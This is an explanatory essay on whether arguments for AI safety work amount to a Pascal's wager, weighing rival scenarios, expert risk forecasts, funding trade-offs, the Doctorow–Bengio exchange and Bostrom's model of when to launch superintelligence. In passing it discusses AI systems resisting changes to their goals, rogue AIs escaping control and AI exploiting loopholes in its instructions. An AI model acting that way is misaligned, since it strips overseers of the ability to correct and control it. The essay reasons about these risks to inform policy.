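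A bettor needs to know whether a god would reward belief or honest doubt, and can't work that out from the claim that the god is perfect. Similarly, "safety work lowers the risk" and "safety work raises the risk" are equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to decide which is more probable.

Elaborate stories are improbable because every detail has to be true. If a story requires ten independent events, each with a one-in-ten chance, its probability is one in ten billion. This also counts against detailed stories about how an AI might take over the world. But the general claim that people might lose control of AI is true if any of many such stories is true, so it is more probable than each of them.

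### What safety engineers consider

James Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, thinks philosophers have forgotten what decisions are like. Engineers responsible for a nuclear power plant deal with the risks that, as far as they know, have a real chance of occurring. They don't conclude from a "many catastrophes objection" that no precaution is worthwhile. Courts also set aside remote possibilities, and the English judge Lord Denning held in 1947 that a remote possibility of innocence doesn't prevent proof beyond reasonable doubt, because otherwise fanciful possibilities would defeat justice.

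Franklin distinguishes realistic options from fanciful ones by the grounds for believing in them. The relevant probabilities are subjective, since a decision-maker can use only what is in his own mind, but he has a duty to inform himself and to fit his beliefs to the evidence. Nobody has any evidence for a god that a philosopher has just invented, so the probability that it exists should be zero. That probability could rise if somebody found a "half-way reasonable argument" for the god.

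A person who gave an invented god a credence of exactly zero could never raise it in response to evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising beliefs, the new credence in a hypothesis is the old one multiplied by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. So it makes more sense to read Franklin's zero as a credence so low that a person can leave the option out until somebody provides a reason to include it.

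The more serious difficulty is that, according to Hansson, risk analysts developed engineers' methods for well-defined hazards of familiar technologies, such as the accidental explosion of a bomb. When a technology doesn't exist yet, people may not know what it will look like, what it could do or how anybody will react to it. An engineer who considered only risks with a track record would ignore the scenario in which people lose control of advanced AI, along with the invented gods. Franklin doesn't require a track record, only some argument that bears on whether a claim is true.

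### Being blameless for ignoring an option

Another defense of the wager is that someone with deep roots in a religious community may find every other religion unthinkable, and may be blameless, or even praiseworthy, for not considering the others. A Jewish Pascal would then choose between Judaism and unbelief, a Muslim one between Islam and unbelief, and each could wager rationally on his own religion.

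This is a humane account of how people live, and few would blame a busy nurse for never having thought about rival AI scenarios. But blameless people can still be wrong about a danger. If some AI researchers find it unthinkable that their work could backfire, and some critics find an AI catastrophe unthinkable, the defense may be a valid excuse for both groups, but it doesn't help us decide which is right. It is even less useful to a government, which has to justify its spending to people with different loyalties.

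### Whether the size of the probability is enough

The essayist who imagined ecstatically happy crabs gave a simpler answer, that bizarre rivals matter only to people who act on chances as small as one in a sextillion. Acting on a chance of 1% or 10% is more like an ordinary gamble. If you know that a library gives away free ice cream one day a week but have forgotten which day, it isn't absurd to go and check. The essayist also imagined asking engineers whether their technology might kill everyone on Earth. Those working on electric airplanes or malaria vaccines would be baffled, but those working on nuclear bombs or bioengineering would not.

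A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today is an expected loss of 80 million lives. A rival disaster with a one-in-a-sextillion chance of happening would need to kill 8 × 10²⁸ people to match it. A project that lowers the risk by only one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, and the same rival would need to kill 8 × 10²⁴ people to match that. Both numbers far exceed 8 billion, so a disaster that improbable could not come close by killing only people now alive.

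A reader objected that the tiny probability in the comparison with Pascal is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, not the chance of extinction, which may well be large. The claim that reducing extinction risk outweighs nearly everything else depends on that vast future, which becomes less likely as extinction becomes more likely. The reader agreed that a 10% chance of extinction deserves great concern even without counting distant generations.

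Once an advocate of AI safety work counts septillions of future people, a critic can count them too, and invented rival scenarios become large enough to matter again. The appeal to likely extinction is weaker, because raising the chance of extinction from 1% to 50% only about halves the chance of a vast future. If that chance is tiny, it must be for some other reason. The argument from size therefore protects the case for AI safety work only when the stakes are people alive now and perhaps the next few generations.

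### Five scenarios

Hansson offers two tests for arguments that rest on a mere possibility. An argument fails the test of alternative effects if the same act could, at least as plausibly, have an opposite effect that matters as much. For example, critics warn that armies could attack with insect-sized flying robots, but governments could also use these robots to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. An argument fails the test of alternative causes if the feared result is at least as plausible without the act. Some people fear a "nano divide" between those who have nanotechnology and those who don't, but any useful technology could create such a gap, including one funded in place of nanotechnology.

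The tests apply only when both effects are bare possibilities. If there is evidence that one effect is more likely, a critic can't defeat the argument by imagining the opposite. Defeating an argument also doesn't establish the opposite conclusion, unless the opposite effect matters more.

| Scenario | Support besides the size of the stakes | Opposite effect or alternative cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
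| The Large Hadron Collider makes a black hole that destroys the Earth | Some theories allow the black hole to form, but not to last | Cosmic rays cause similar collisions anyway | Investigate, then dismiss |
| Vaccines produce monster mosquitoes | None | Leaving people unvaccinated might produce them | Ignore |
| Somebody is simulating our world and switches it off if we build advanced AI | Some for a simulation, none for the reason to end it | They might switch it off if we don't build AI | Ignore for now |
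| A future AI punishes people who didn't help to build it | Very little for the punishment | Another AI might punish people who did help | Ignore |
| People lose control of advanced AI | A detailed argument, and tests on existing systems | Advanced AI might prevent a different catastrophe | Count, along with its opposite |

The fear about the collider was sincere. According to Physics World, Walter Wagner, a trained nuclear physicist, and his colleague Luis Sancho filed a lawsuit in Hawaii to stop it from starting up. There was also a partial explanation of how the disaster could happen. General relativity implies that gravity between colliding particles is far too weak to create a black hole, but in some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space it could be strong enough. The black hole would then have to last long enough to do harm, although physicists expect one that small to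 evaporate almost at once. Stephen Hawking predicted this evaporation in the 1970s, but nobody has directly observed it.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, checked the fear about the collider's safety against cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the collider's energy have struck the Earth since it formed, while about 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the collider's two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's research programs on Earth.

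The comparison is imperfect because black holes created by cosmic rays would move fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while the collider's could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues reply that most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped those made by cosmic rays long ago. They also consider how fast a trapped neutral black hole could grow. If space-time has seven or more dimensions, the black hole would take billions of years to do any harm. If only five or six dimensions matter at the collider's energies, black holes would have had effects that astronomers could detect. Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, which might make a reader suspicious, but outsiders can check the cosmic-ray argument. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* records that CERN's council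 also requested an independent opinion on the review.

The monster mosquitoes come from the essay on AI and Pascal's wager, which uses them as an example of a worry that nobody has. Every rule except blamelessness clearly excludes them. They have no tradition and no sincere believers, the story needs many unlikely details, and an engineer would find nothing to investigate. A malaria vaccine prepares the human immune system to fight a parasite, and nobody has suggested how that could make an insect larger.

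The simulation itself has more support than the mosquitoes, because Bostrom has argued that if advanced civilizations run enough simulations of their ancestors, most people with experiences like ours are living in one. But we can't infer from his argument what would make the operators stop the simulation. They might end it because an AI inside it used too much computing power, or because people never built one and the operators lost interest.

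Pasternack's rule excludes gods who would make reasoning unreliable, such as a demon who corrupts people's arithmetic, because anyone who bets on the demon has to trust a calculation that is untrustworthy if the demon exists. The rule only partly excludes the simulation. Simulated people might add correctly, but everything they know about computers and motives would come from inside the simulation, so they would have little idea what the operators wanted.

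The punishing AI comes from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment named after the person who posted it online in 2010. In it, a powerful future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it, and fear of this punishment drives them to help. The obvious reply is that another AI could punish the people who did help. A defender might say that the two are not equally likely, because an AI that punished its helpers would discourage people from building it. Future AIs also won't be a random sample of all possible minds, since companies build them to do useful work.

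Even with these points, the basilisk argument fails. By the time the AI exists, punishing anyone can't make its creation more likely, so the threat works only if people can predict many years ahead that it will punish them anyway. And if one AI could have this motive, so could its competitors. Someone who helped one company build its system would be a target for every other company's system, as a Christian is for a god who saves only Muslims. An AI that cared about human survival might favor people who were careful over those who hurried.

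Losing control of advanced AI is different because people can argue about how likely it is without mentioning how terrible it would be. Häggström's argument that a machine will resist changes to its goals may be mistaken, but critics can dispute its steps, and researchers can test current systems for early signs of the behavior. The scenario also passes the test of alternative causes, because it can't happen unless somebody builds advanced AI.

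The loss-of-control scenario doesn't pass the test of alternative effects so easily. Leben's Catastrophe β, in which humanity dies out because it never built the AI that could have saved it, also has some support, since a capable AI might reduce other dangers. People who count the loss of control should count this scenario too, though the two need not be equally probable.

### Support that doesn't depend on the stakes

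Apart from blamelessness, which is about the person choosing, the rules are all rough ways of identifying live scenarios, meaning those with some support besides the size of their stakes, such as a known mechanism, a precedent or a measurement. Franklin's engineers are looking for evidence. A tradition matters if the people who examined it found reasons to accept it, and simplicity matters because each additional detail needs its own support.

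You can apply the test by imagining that the stakes are trivial. Physicists could still debate whether the collider would make black holes if the only danger were a cracked wall, but hardly anyone would believe in the basilisk if it threatened only a parking fine. If a scenario would lose all its support with trivial stakes, nobody has a reason to change a decision because its stakes are large.

The same test applies to critics and advocates of AI safety work. A critic can't refute the case for that work with an unsupported scenario, but advocates have to count any scenario in which it backfires through a plausible mechanism.

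How much support a scenario needs is unclear. Saka complains that defenders of the wager never clearly define a "genuine option", and Franklin doesn't explain how good a "half-way reasonable argument" has to be. Franklin also thinks that an ongoing debate among apparently intelligent people is enough to give God's existence more than zero credence. By that standard, the simulation might have to be counted too.

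A scenario can also have support for only some of its steps. In Manson's story about emission cuts and nuclear war, the 1930s are a precedent for militarists gaining power during a depression, but they are no evidence that the cuts would cause a depression. It seems reasonable to judge such a scenario by its weakest necessary step, though people will disagree about which step that is and how weak it is.

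Support comes in degrees, so calling a scenario live doesn't determine its probability. In Hansson's example, someone warns a smoker that cigarettes can kill him. The smoker replies that the newspapers say the same about eggs, meat and milk, and he can't give up everything. The other person answers that those dangers are quite uncertain, whereas scientists have shown that smoking kills about half of smokers prematurely. Advocates of AI safety work have stronger grounds for concern than the smoker has about eggs, but they don't yet have a figure like the one for cigarettes.

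## Other catastrophes that compete for the same resources

Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and extreme warming all have known mechanisms, so anyone who counts the loss of control of AI as a risk has to count them too. They compete with AI safety work for resources, but they can't cancel the case for it as an opposite scenario might. They affect its priority only if the same resources would do more good if spent on them. If a vaccine project would save more lives than an AI safety project for the same money, a funder should pay for both if possible and otherwise choose the vaccine project.

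A funder needs to know how much good the next dollar or researcher would do in each field. That depends on how probable and how deadly each catastrophe is, and on how much money and talent the field already has.

### How probable each catastrophe is

The most direct comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). It defined a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, and how likely a catastrophe was from any cause.

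The answers depended on how fast AI improves. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median estimate for AI falls to 2%. The median share of total risk that experts attributed to AI was about two-thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress, so an expert who expects slow progress has reason to think that most of the risk comes from other causes.

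For engineered pandemics, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts of the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median forecast from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, so the higher figure is probably the relevant one.

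The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes a survey about the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters.

| Event | Who answered | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | AI experts | 10% with rapid AI progress, 2% with slow |
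| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | AI experts | 15% with rapid AI progress |
| A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people, in 2028 | Biosecurity and biology experts | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people, by 2045 | Nuclear experts | 5% |

The figures in the last column can't be compared directly because the questions cover different periods and death tolls. Spread evenly over each period, they come to about 0.14% a year for AI with rapid progress, 0.25% for nuclear war and 1.5% for the epidemic. Multiplying each annual figure by the minimum death toll in its question reverses the order, giving about a million expected deaths a year from AI, 25,000 from nuclear war and 1,500 from the epidemic.

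Those are minimums, and a nuclear war could be far worse. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a research review, cites a model in which a war between the United States and Russia kills over 5 billion people, mostly because smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. If every war in the forecast were that bad, the expected toll would be about 12.5 million a year, close to the 11 million or so for an AI catastrophe that killed everybody. Other modelers expect much less smoke. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and that losing control of AI is the scenario most directly linked to extinction. Counting future generations therefore favors AI safety work over preventing nuclear war.

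Climate extremes are harder to compare. The World Economic Forum ranks environmental dangers beside technological ones, but respondents to its 2025–2026 survey pick the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026", which could mean either a recession or the end of civilization. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that climate scientists have narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5°C and 4°C, which made the worst outcomes look less probable. But one recent model suggests that at very high concentrations a type of cloud could break up, adding another 8°C. Researchers disagree about whether warming could cause extinction, and warming could also make other catastrophes more likely.

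Lasting totalitarian rule need not kill a large share of humanity, so questions about death tolls miss it. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to covering it when it asked its panel how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them. But a country can regain its democracy, and losing it would be a catastrophe on the scale of the others only if the loss were permanent. Bengio warns that advanced AI could help autocrats stay in power and might even bring about an autocratic world government. If he is right, totalitarian rule is partly an AI risk.

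Some panel members argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other kind of danger that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial, separate risks. This choice affects the totals for each risk, because if a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, one forecaster will count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics.

### How far to trust the forecasts

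Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who is asked. The figure that advocates quote most often comes from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Bengio describes this as the probability of extinction-level harm, but the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but do not control their future. The 2026 paper also reports answers to an adapted version of the question from the audience of a public event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, which the paper suggests is largely because people who attend such events are already worried.

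Prominent individuals disagree even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, calls every estimate a wild guess but thinks such a catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Older comparisons also put AI near the top. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, including one in ten from AI that is not aligned with human values and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. He meant these only as orders of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that critics thought the pandemic figure too high. Hadshar describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%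 and superforecasters put it at 2.1%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* For engineered pathogens, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives medians of 3% and 0.8%, respectively. Both groups therefore thought AI the more likely cause, though they disagreed about by how much.

The tournament's experts were not a neutral sample. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* reports that 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, and that the biologists among them included 12 graduate students. The newer surveys have larger or more specialized panels, but the only direct comparison between AI and other catastrophes still comes from AI experts.

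### Where the next dollar goes

Reliable current funding totals for these fields are scarce, partly because people disagree about where each field begins. A vaccine factory protects against engineered viruses as well as flu, and a company that trains its AI to follow instructions is doing both safety work and product development. Figures for single organizations are more reliable. The Decoder reports that LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio launched to build safer AI, has about $30 million from philanthropists and foundations. But a donor can't tell from one budget whether AI safety work has more money than pandemic prevention.

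Comparing these risks also requires looking at how much total funding each one receives. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and an equally bad pandemic has a 1% chance, while AI safety work receives $1 billion a year and pandemic prevention receives $50 million. The AI catastrophe is then five times as likely as the pandemic, but work on it receives twenty times the funding.

If a dollar always removed the same fraction of a risk, the next dollar would do five times as much good in AI safety as in pandemic prevention. But the first money in a field usually pays for the most promising projects, and later money achieves less. If each doubling of a field's budget instead removes the same share of its original risk, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the probability of the catastrophe divided by the field's funding. This is 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005 for AI and 1 ÷ 50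 = 0.02 for pandemics, so the next dollar does four times as much good in pandemic prevention.

| When a field's funding doubles, the value of its next dollar | Value of the next AI dollar compared with the next pandemic dollar |
|---|---|
| stays the same | 5 times as much |
| falls by 29% | 1.1 times as much |
| falls by 31% | about equal |
| falls by half | a quarter as much |

The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. Two people who agree on both probabilities and both budgets can reach opposite conclusions if one thinks doubling a budget cuts the value of the next dollar by a quarter and the other thinks it halves that value.

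The example also assumes that equal budgets would remove equal fractions of the two risks. If AI safety work were more than four times as effective at reducing its risk, the next dollar should go to AI even under the last row's assumption. If nobody had useful ideas for making AI safe, the money would do more good elsewhere, however probable an AI catastrophe was. A funder could therefore learn more from a forecast of what a remedy would achieve than from another forecast of the danger.

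In the biosecurity study, the median expert put the annual epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass the safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Respondents to the nuclear survey considered a channel for several countries to communicate during a crisis more promising than better-known proposals, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

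In the invented example, if doubling a budget halves the value of the next dollar, all new money should go to pandemic prevention until that field has $200 million, which takes another $150 million. After that, donors should give AI five dollars for every dollar they give to pandemic prevention. People can therefore agree that AI should get most of the money and still be right to give their own to something else. The same reasoning applies to researchers, although a field can have plenty of money and too few skilled people, or the reverse.

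### Doctorow's side-bet

The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow thinks the competing catastrophe is already happening. On April 10, 2026, he appeared with Bengio and the filmmaker Astra Taylor on a panel that the McGill Institute for the Study of Canada hosted in Montreal. Six days later, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow recalled Bengio insisting that it was wildly irresponsible not to take precautions when superhuman AI might do horrible things. Doctorow saw this argument as a version of Pascal's wager.

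Doctorow doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so. He worries that salesmen will persuade bosses to replace workers with software that can't do their jobs. He expects the companies behind the software to go bankrupt and a third of the stock market to disappear, followed by austerity and then fascism. He also expects that nobody will be left who remembers how to do the work.

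Doctorow's own objection to the AI wager is to ask, "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a godlike machine, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wants another $2–3 trillion. Elon Musk has proposed surrounding the sun with satellites to capture its energy for AI. If that doesn't work either, Doctorow sees no reason why believers wouldn't blame the loss on having bet too little and ask for a second sun, or two thousand, without ever stopping.

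This is a good question for people building AI, but Bengio wants to restrain them. Safety researchers face a different version of it, because if the disaster never comes, nobody may know whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. They can still say in advance what would lower their estimates of the risk, such as a long stall in AI progress or a control method that keeps working as systems improve. So far, the surprises have mostly been reasons to raise those estimates, as when AI matched the virologists years before most experts expected.

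Doctorow then looks for common ground. He too is terrified of artificial life forms that people created and can no longer control, but he means limited liability corporations, which already exist. He says they corrupt what the public knows and take over legislatures, agencies and courts. He warns that Donald Trump could order John Deere to shut down every tractor in a country, or force Denmark to give up Greenland by cutting off its access to American software. These are serious threats to a country. Doctorow also says corporations threaten human extinction, but he doesn't explain how these threats would lead to it.

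Doctorow's remedy is an internet that doesn't depend on American companies, built from free and open platforms and firmware that anyone can inspect. He calls these "international digital public goods", close to the phrase Bengio uses for the AI he wants to build. Doctorow proposes a "side-bet" on Pascal's wager, in which Bengio's supporters treat the new internet as a prototype for their own project and help build it first. He argues that defeating the corporations may leave nobody able to create the dangerous AI. If the danger remains, he promises to help fight it, along with many people who have experience building public goods.

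### Bengio's side

Bengio had already answered some of this in 2024. People had asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject "would suck all the air out of the room" and draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing to human rights. He replied that nobody asks climate campaigners to stop because they might distract from child labor. He thought people worried about catastrophic risks and people worried about human rights should be allies, since both want governments to regulate AI. He also shares Doctorow's distrust of companies, pointing to fossil fuel producers and the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. He expects a superhuman AI to find loopholes in its instructions, as corporate lawyers find them in laws.

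Yoshua Bengio rejects the comparison with Pascal because a 5% chance isn't tiny and the losses needn't be infinite. He doesn't claim to know when superhuman AI will arrive, but he argues that laws and treaties can take decades to put in place, so governments should start on them before anyone is sure. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 international report on AI safety, he said that total denial was no longer possible because "we're starting to see empirical evidence" of the risks.

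Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, names three dangers: weak groups using AI to cause chaos, strong ones using it to concentrate power, and rogue AIs escaping control. The second is close to Doctorow's fear. Bengio concludes that the world should manage advanced AI as a global public good. LawZero, his attempt to start doing this, aims to build AI that can oversee independent agents without acting as one. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had become more optimistic.

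The two men's remedies overlap less than the shared phrase suggests. Both want technology that the public can inspect and no company controls. But open tractor firmware wouldn't stop a company from training an AI it can't control, and Bengio has doubts about openness. He warns that publishing the inner workings of a powerful AI makes it easier to misuse and makes flaws found later impossible to repair.

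Doctorow and Bengio also disagree about timing, since Doctorow would deal with corporations first. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median estimates, assuming rapid progress, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. A delay of a few years might therefore do little harm if preparation could wait, but Bengio thinks it can't.

### Remedies that several scenarios share

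The side-bet is still useful for checking whether one act would help against both dangers. When it would, people can agree on the act without first agreeing which danger is greater. The safeguards in the biosecurity study are a clearer example than Doctorow's, since protecting AI models from misuse is both AI safety work and pandemic prevention. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues more broadly for resilience, since a civilization that handles pandemics, nuclear tensions and environmental damage well would have more resources and better institutions for dealing with any threat to its existence.

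Suppose three projects cost the same. One removes 1% of the risk from AI, one removes 1% of the risk from pandemics, and a shared one removes 0.6% of each. The table shows how much each project reduces the chance of catastrophe, in chances per 100,000.

| | AI risk 5%, pandemic risk 1% | Both risks 3% | AI risk 1%, pandemic risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI project | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Pandemic project | 10 | 30 | 50 |
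| Shared project | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Someone sure that AI is the greater danger should choose the AI project, but someone undecided between the left and right columns should choose the shared project unless they are more than 65% confident in one of them. This holds only if the shared project reduces each risk enough. If it removed only 0.4% of each risk, it would score 24 in every column, and choosing at random between the other two projects would do better on average.

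If no shared remedy is good enough, competition from other catastrophes can defeat the claim that AI comes first. That claim could mean that AI should get the next dollar or that it should get the largest share overall. A critic can refute the first version by finding one neglected field where the dollar would do more good, but refuting the second requires arguing that another catastrophe is worse, more probable or cheaper to prevent. When returns diminish in both AI and the rival field, the usual result is a split budget, and AI may still get most of it.

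A government can split its budget between fields, but a small donor should give everything to whichever field is furthest below its proper share. This works only if donors keep track of one another's gifts. In the example, if a thousand donors followed the same advice by each giving $1 million to pandemic prevention, the field would pass $200 million after the first 150 gifts, and most of the remaining money would have done more good in AI safety.

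## Scenarios in which slowing AI is the greater danger

Some critics think that caution about AI is dangerous, not just that other causes, such as pandemic prevention, deserve priority. Leben's Catastrophe β is an extreme example of such a danger. In milder scenarios, people die of diseases that AI would have cured, other catastrophes strike before AI can help prevent them, or a pause leaves the technology to less careful developers. All of these scenarios, including Leben's, count against safety research only if it slows AI.

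### The deaths that a delay would allow

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a world without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is therefore not safe. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

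Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left to live. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. With a risk of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. The threshold is this high because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be about 33%.

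A more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and a launch would have saved them with a probability of 80%, so the loss is also about two points. The gain is slightly larger at first, and the best wait is about eight months. Bostrom's results for other starting points include these:

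| Share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year | Risk 5% today | Risk 20% today | Risk 50% today | Risk 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of one in 40 per year, which would mean 200 million deaths next year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Using 0.8% in his formula raises the best wait in the example from eight months to nearly eleven years. The right answer is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but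 it is still years.

When the risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it annually, the basic model favors launching now, but someone who values each future year of life 3% less than the year before should wait 29 years. Bostrom also concedes that a medical breakthrough against aging would justify a much longer wait. Such a breakthrough might come from ordinary research or from specialized AI, so a pause that stopped only the most powerful systems could preserve some of the benefits.

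This scenario has the firmest starting point of the opposite scenarios, because the deaths are certain and countable. The claim that superintelligence would prevent most of them is speculative, but if it is true, safety research is extremely valuable. If a successful launch gives everybody 1,400 years, lowering the risk of failure by one percentage point adds 14 years to average life expectancy. So the model supports making AI safer without slowing it down.

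### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's 2026 model counts only people alive today. When he included future generations in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he reached a very different conclusion. He estimated that every second of delay in settling our region of the universe forgoes the chance of more than ten trillion human lives, but he concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is available, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, the eight-month wait in the example above is far too short.

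The two papers are consistent. The 2003 paper ends by considering a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway, and for whom extinction is bad only because it cuts their lives short. Bostrom wrote that if advanced technology might arrive in time to extend those lives, this person has to weigh the danger of dying of old age against the danger of dying in a catastrophe. The 2026 paper quantifies that tradeoff and leaves future generations for later work.

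In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, whose book denied that reducing existential risk is a Pascal's wager, objects to this division of labor. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since a reckless launch might prevent the later work from appearing. He thinks most people would be appalled to learn the risk they would bear if the model were followed, and that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

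In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the view he modeled correct, all things considered, but that it might be one component of a better view. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to caring equally about everybody who might ever live. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about human extinction. This seems right, and a little concern is enough to change the result. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake and each counts for a millionth as much as a present one, together they outweigh the 8 billion people now alive.

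Another reader pointed out that the model treats death as the worst outcome. A few powerful people might control AI and use it to dominate everyone else forever. If some failures are worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower than Bostrom's figures, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

### Hoping against long odds

At Bostrom's 97% threshold, people would be giving up 40 fairly secure years for a 3% chance of 1,400 years. Daniel Speyer's speech *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* considers an even smaller chance of a good outcome. Speyer rejects the usual charge that AI safety advocates rely on a tiny chance of disaster. But he argues that if humanity's survival is extremely unlikely, appealing to a wonderful future is Pascalian too, because it multiplies a tiny chance of utopia by an enormous payoff.

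This applies to pessimists on both sides. An advocate who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed can't justify safety work by the size of the future without relying on the reasoning that the mugger exploits. Anyone who thinks a rushed launch is almost certain to fail, but wants to rush anyway for the sake of paradise, has the same problem. Speyer quotes an April Fools' Day post from 2022 in which Yudkowsky offered people who expect doom a different goal, helping humanity "die with dignity". In the post, a project earns a unit of dignity if it doubles the chance of survival, even from approximately 0% to approximately 0%.

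Speyer doubts that the odds are so low, because so much is unknown. A 3% chance is also far from the one-in-a-sextillion chances that make Pascal's mugging absurd. If the experts who put an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% are roughly right, survival is likely, and neither side's argument depends on a tiny probability.

### Protection against other catastrophes

Advanced AI might also prevent disasters unrelated to AI. In a Bloomberg column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that AI is more likely to lower total existential risk than to raise it, because humanity already faces dangers such as nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and needs better science to deal with them. He admits that nobody can scientifically measure whether AI raises or lowers the total.

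Earlier that year, Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) had called for "radical agnosticism" about AI's long-term effects, since nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He argued that the stable world of recent decades is ending anyway, so refusing AI would not preserve it. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution) objects that complete uncertainty is no reason to expect things to go well. Cowen's agnosticism is also in tension with his claim that AI probably lowers the total risk, which is itself a long-term prediction. Neither of his pieces opposes safety research, some of which he has funded.

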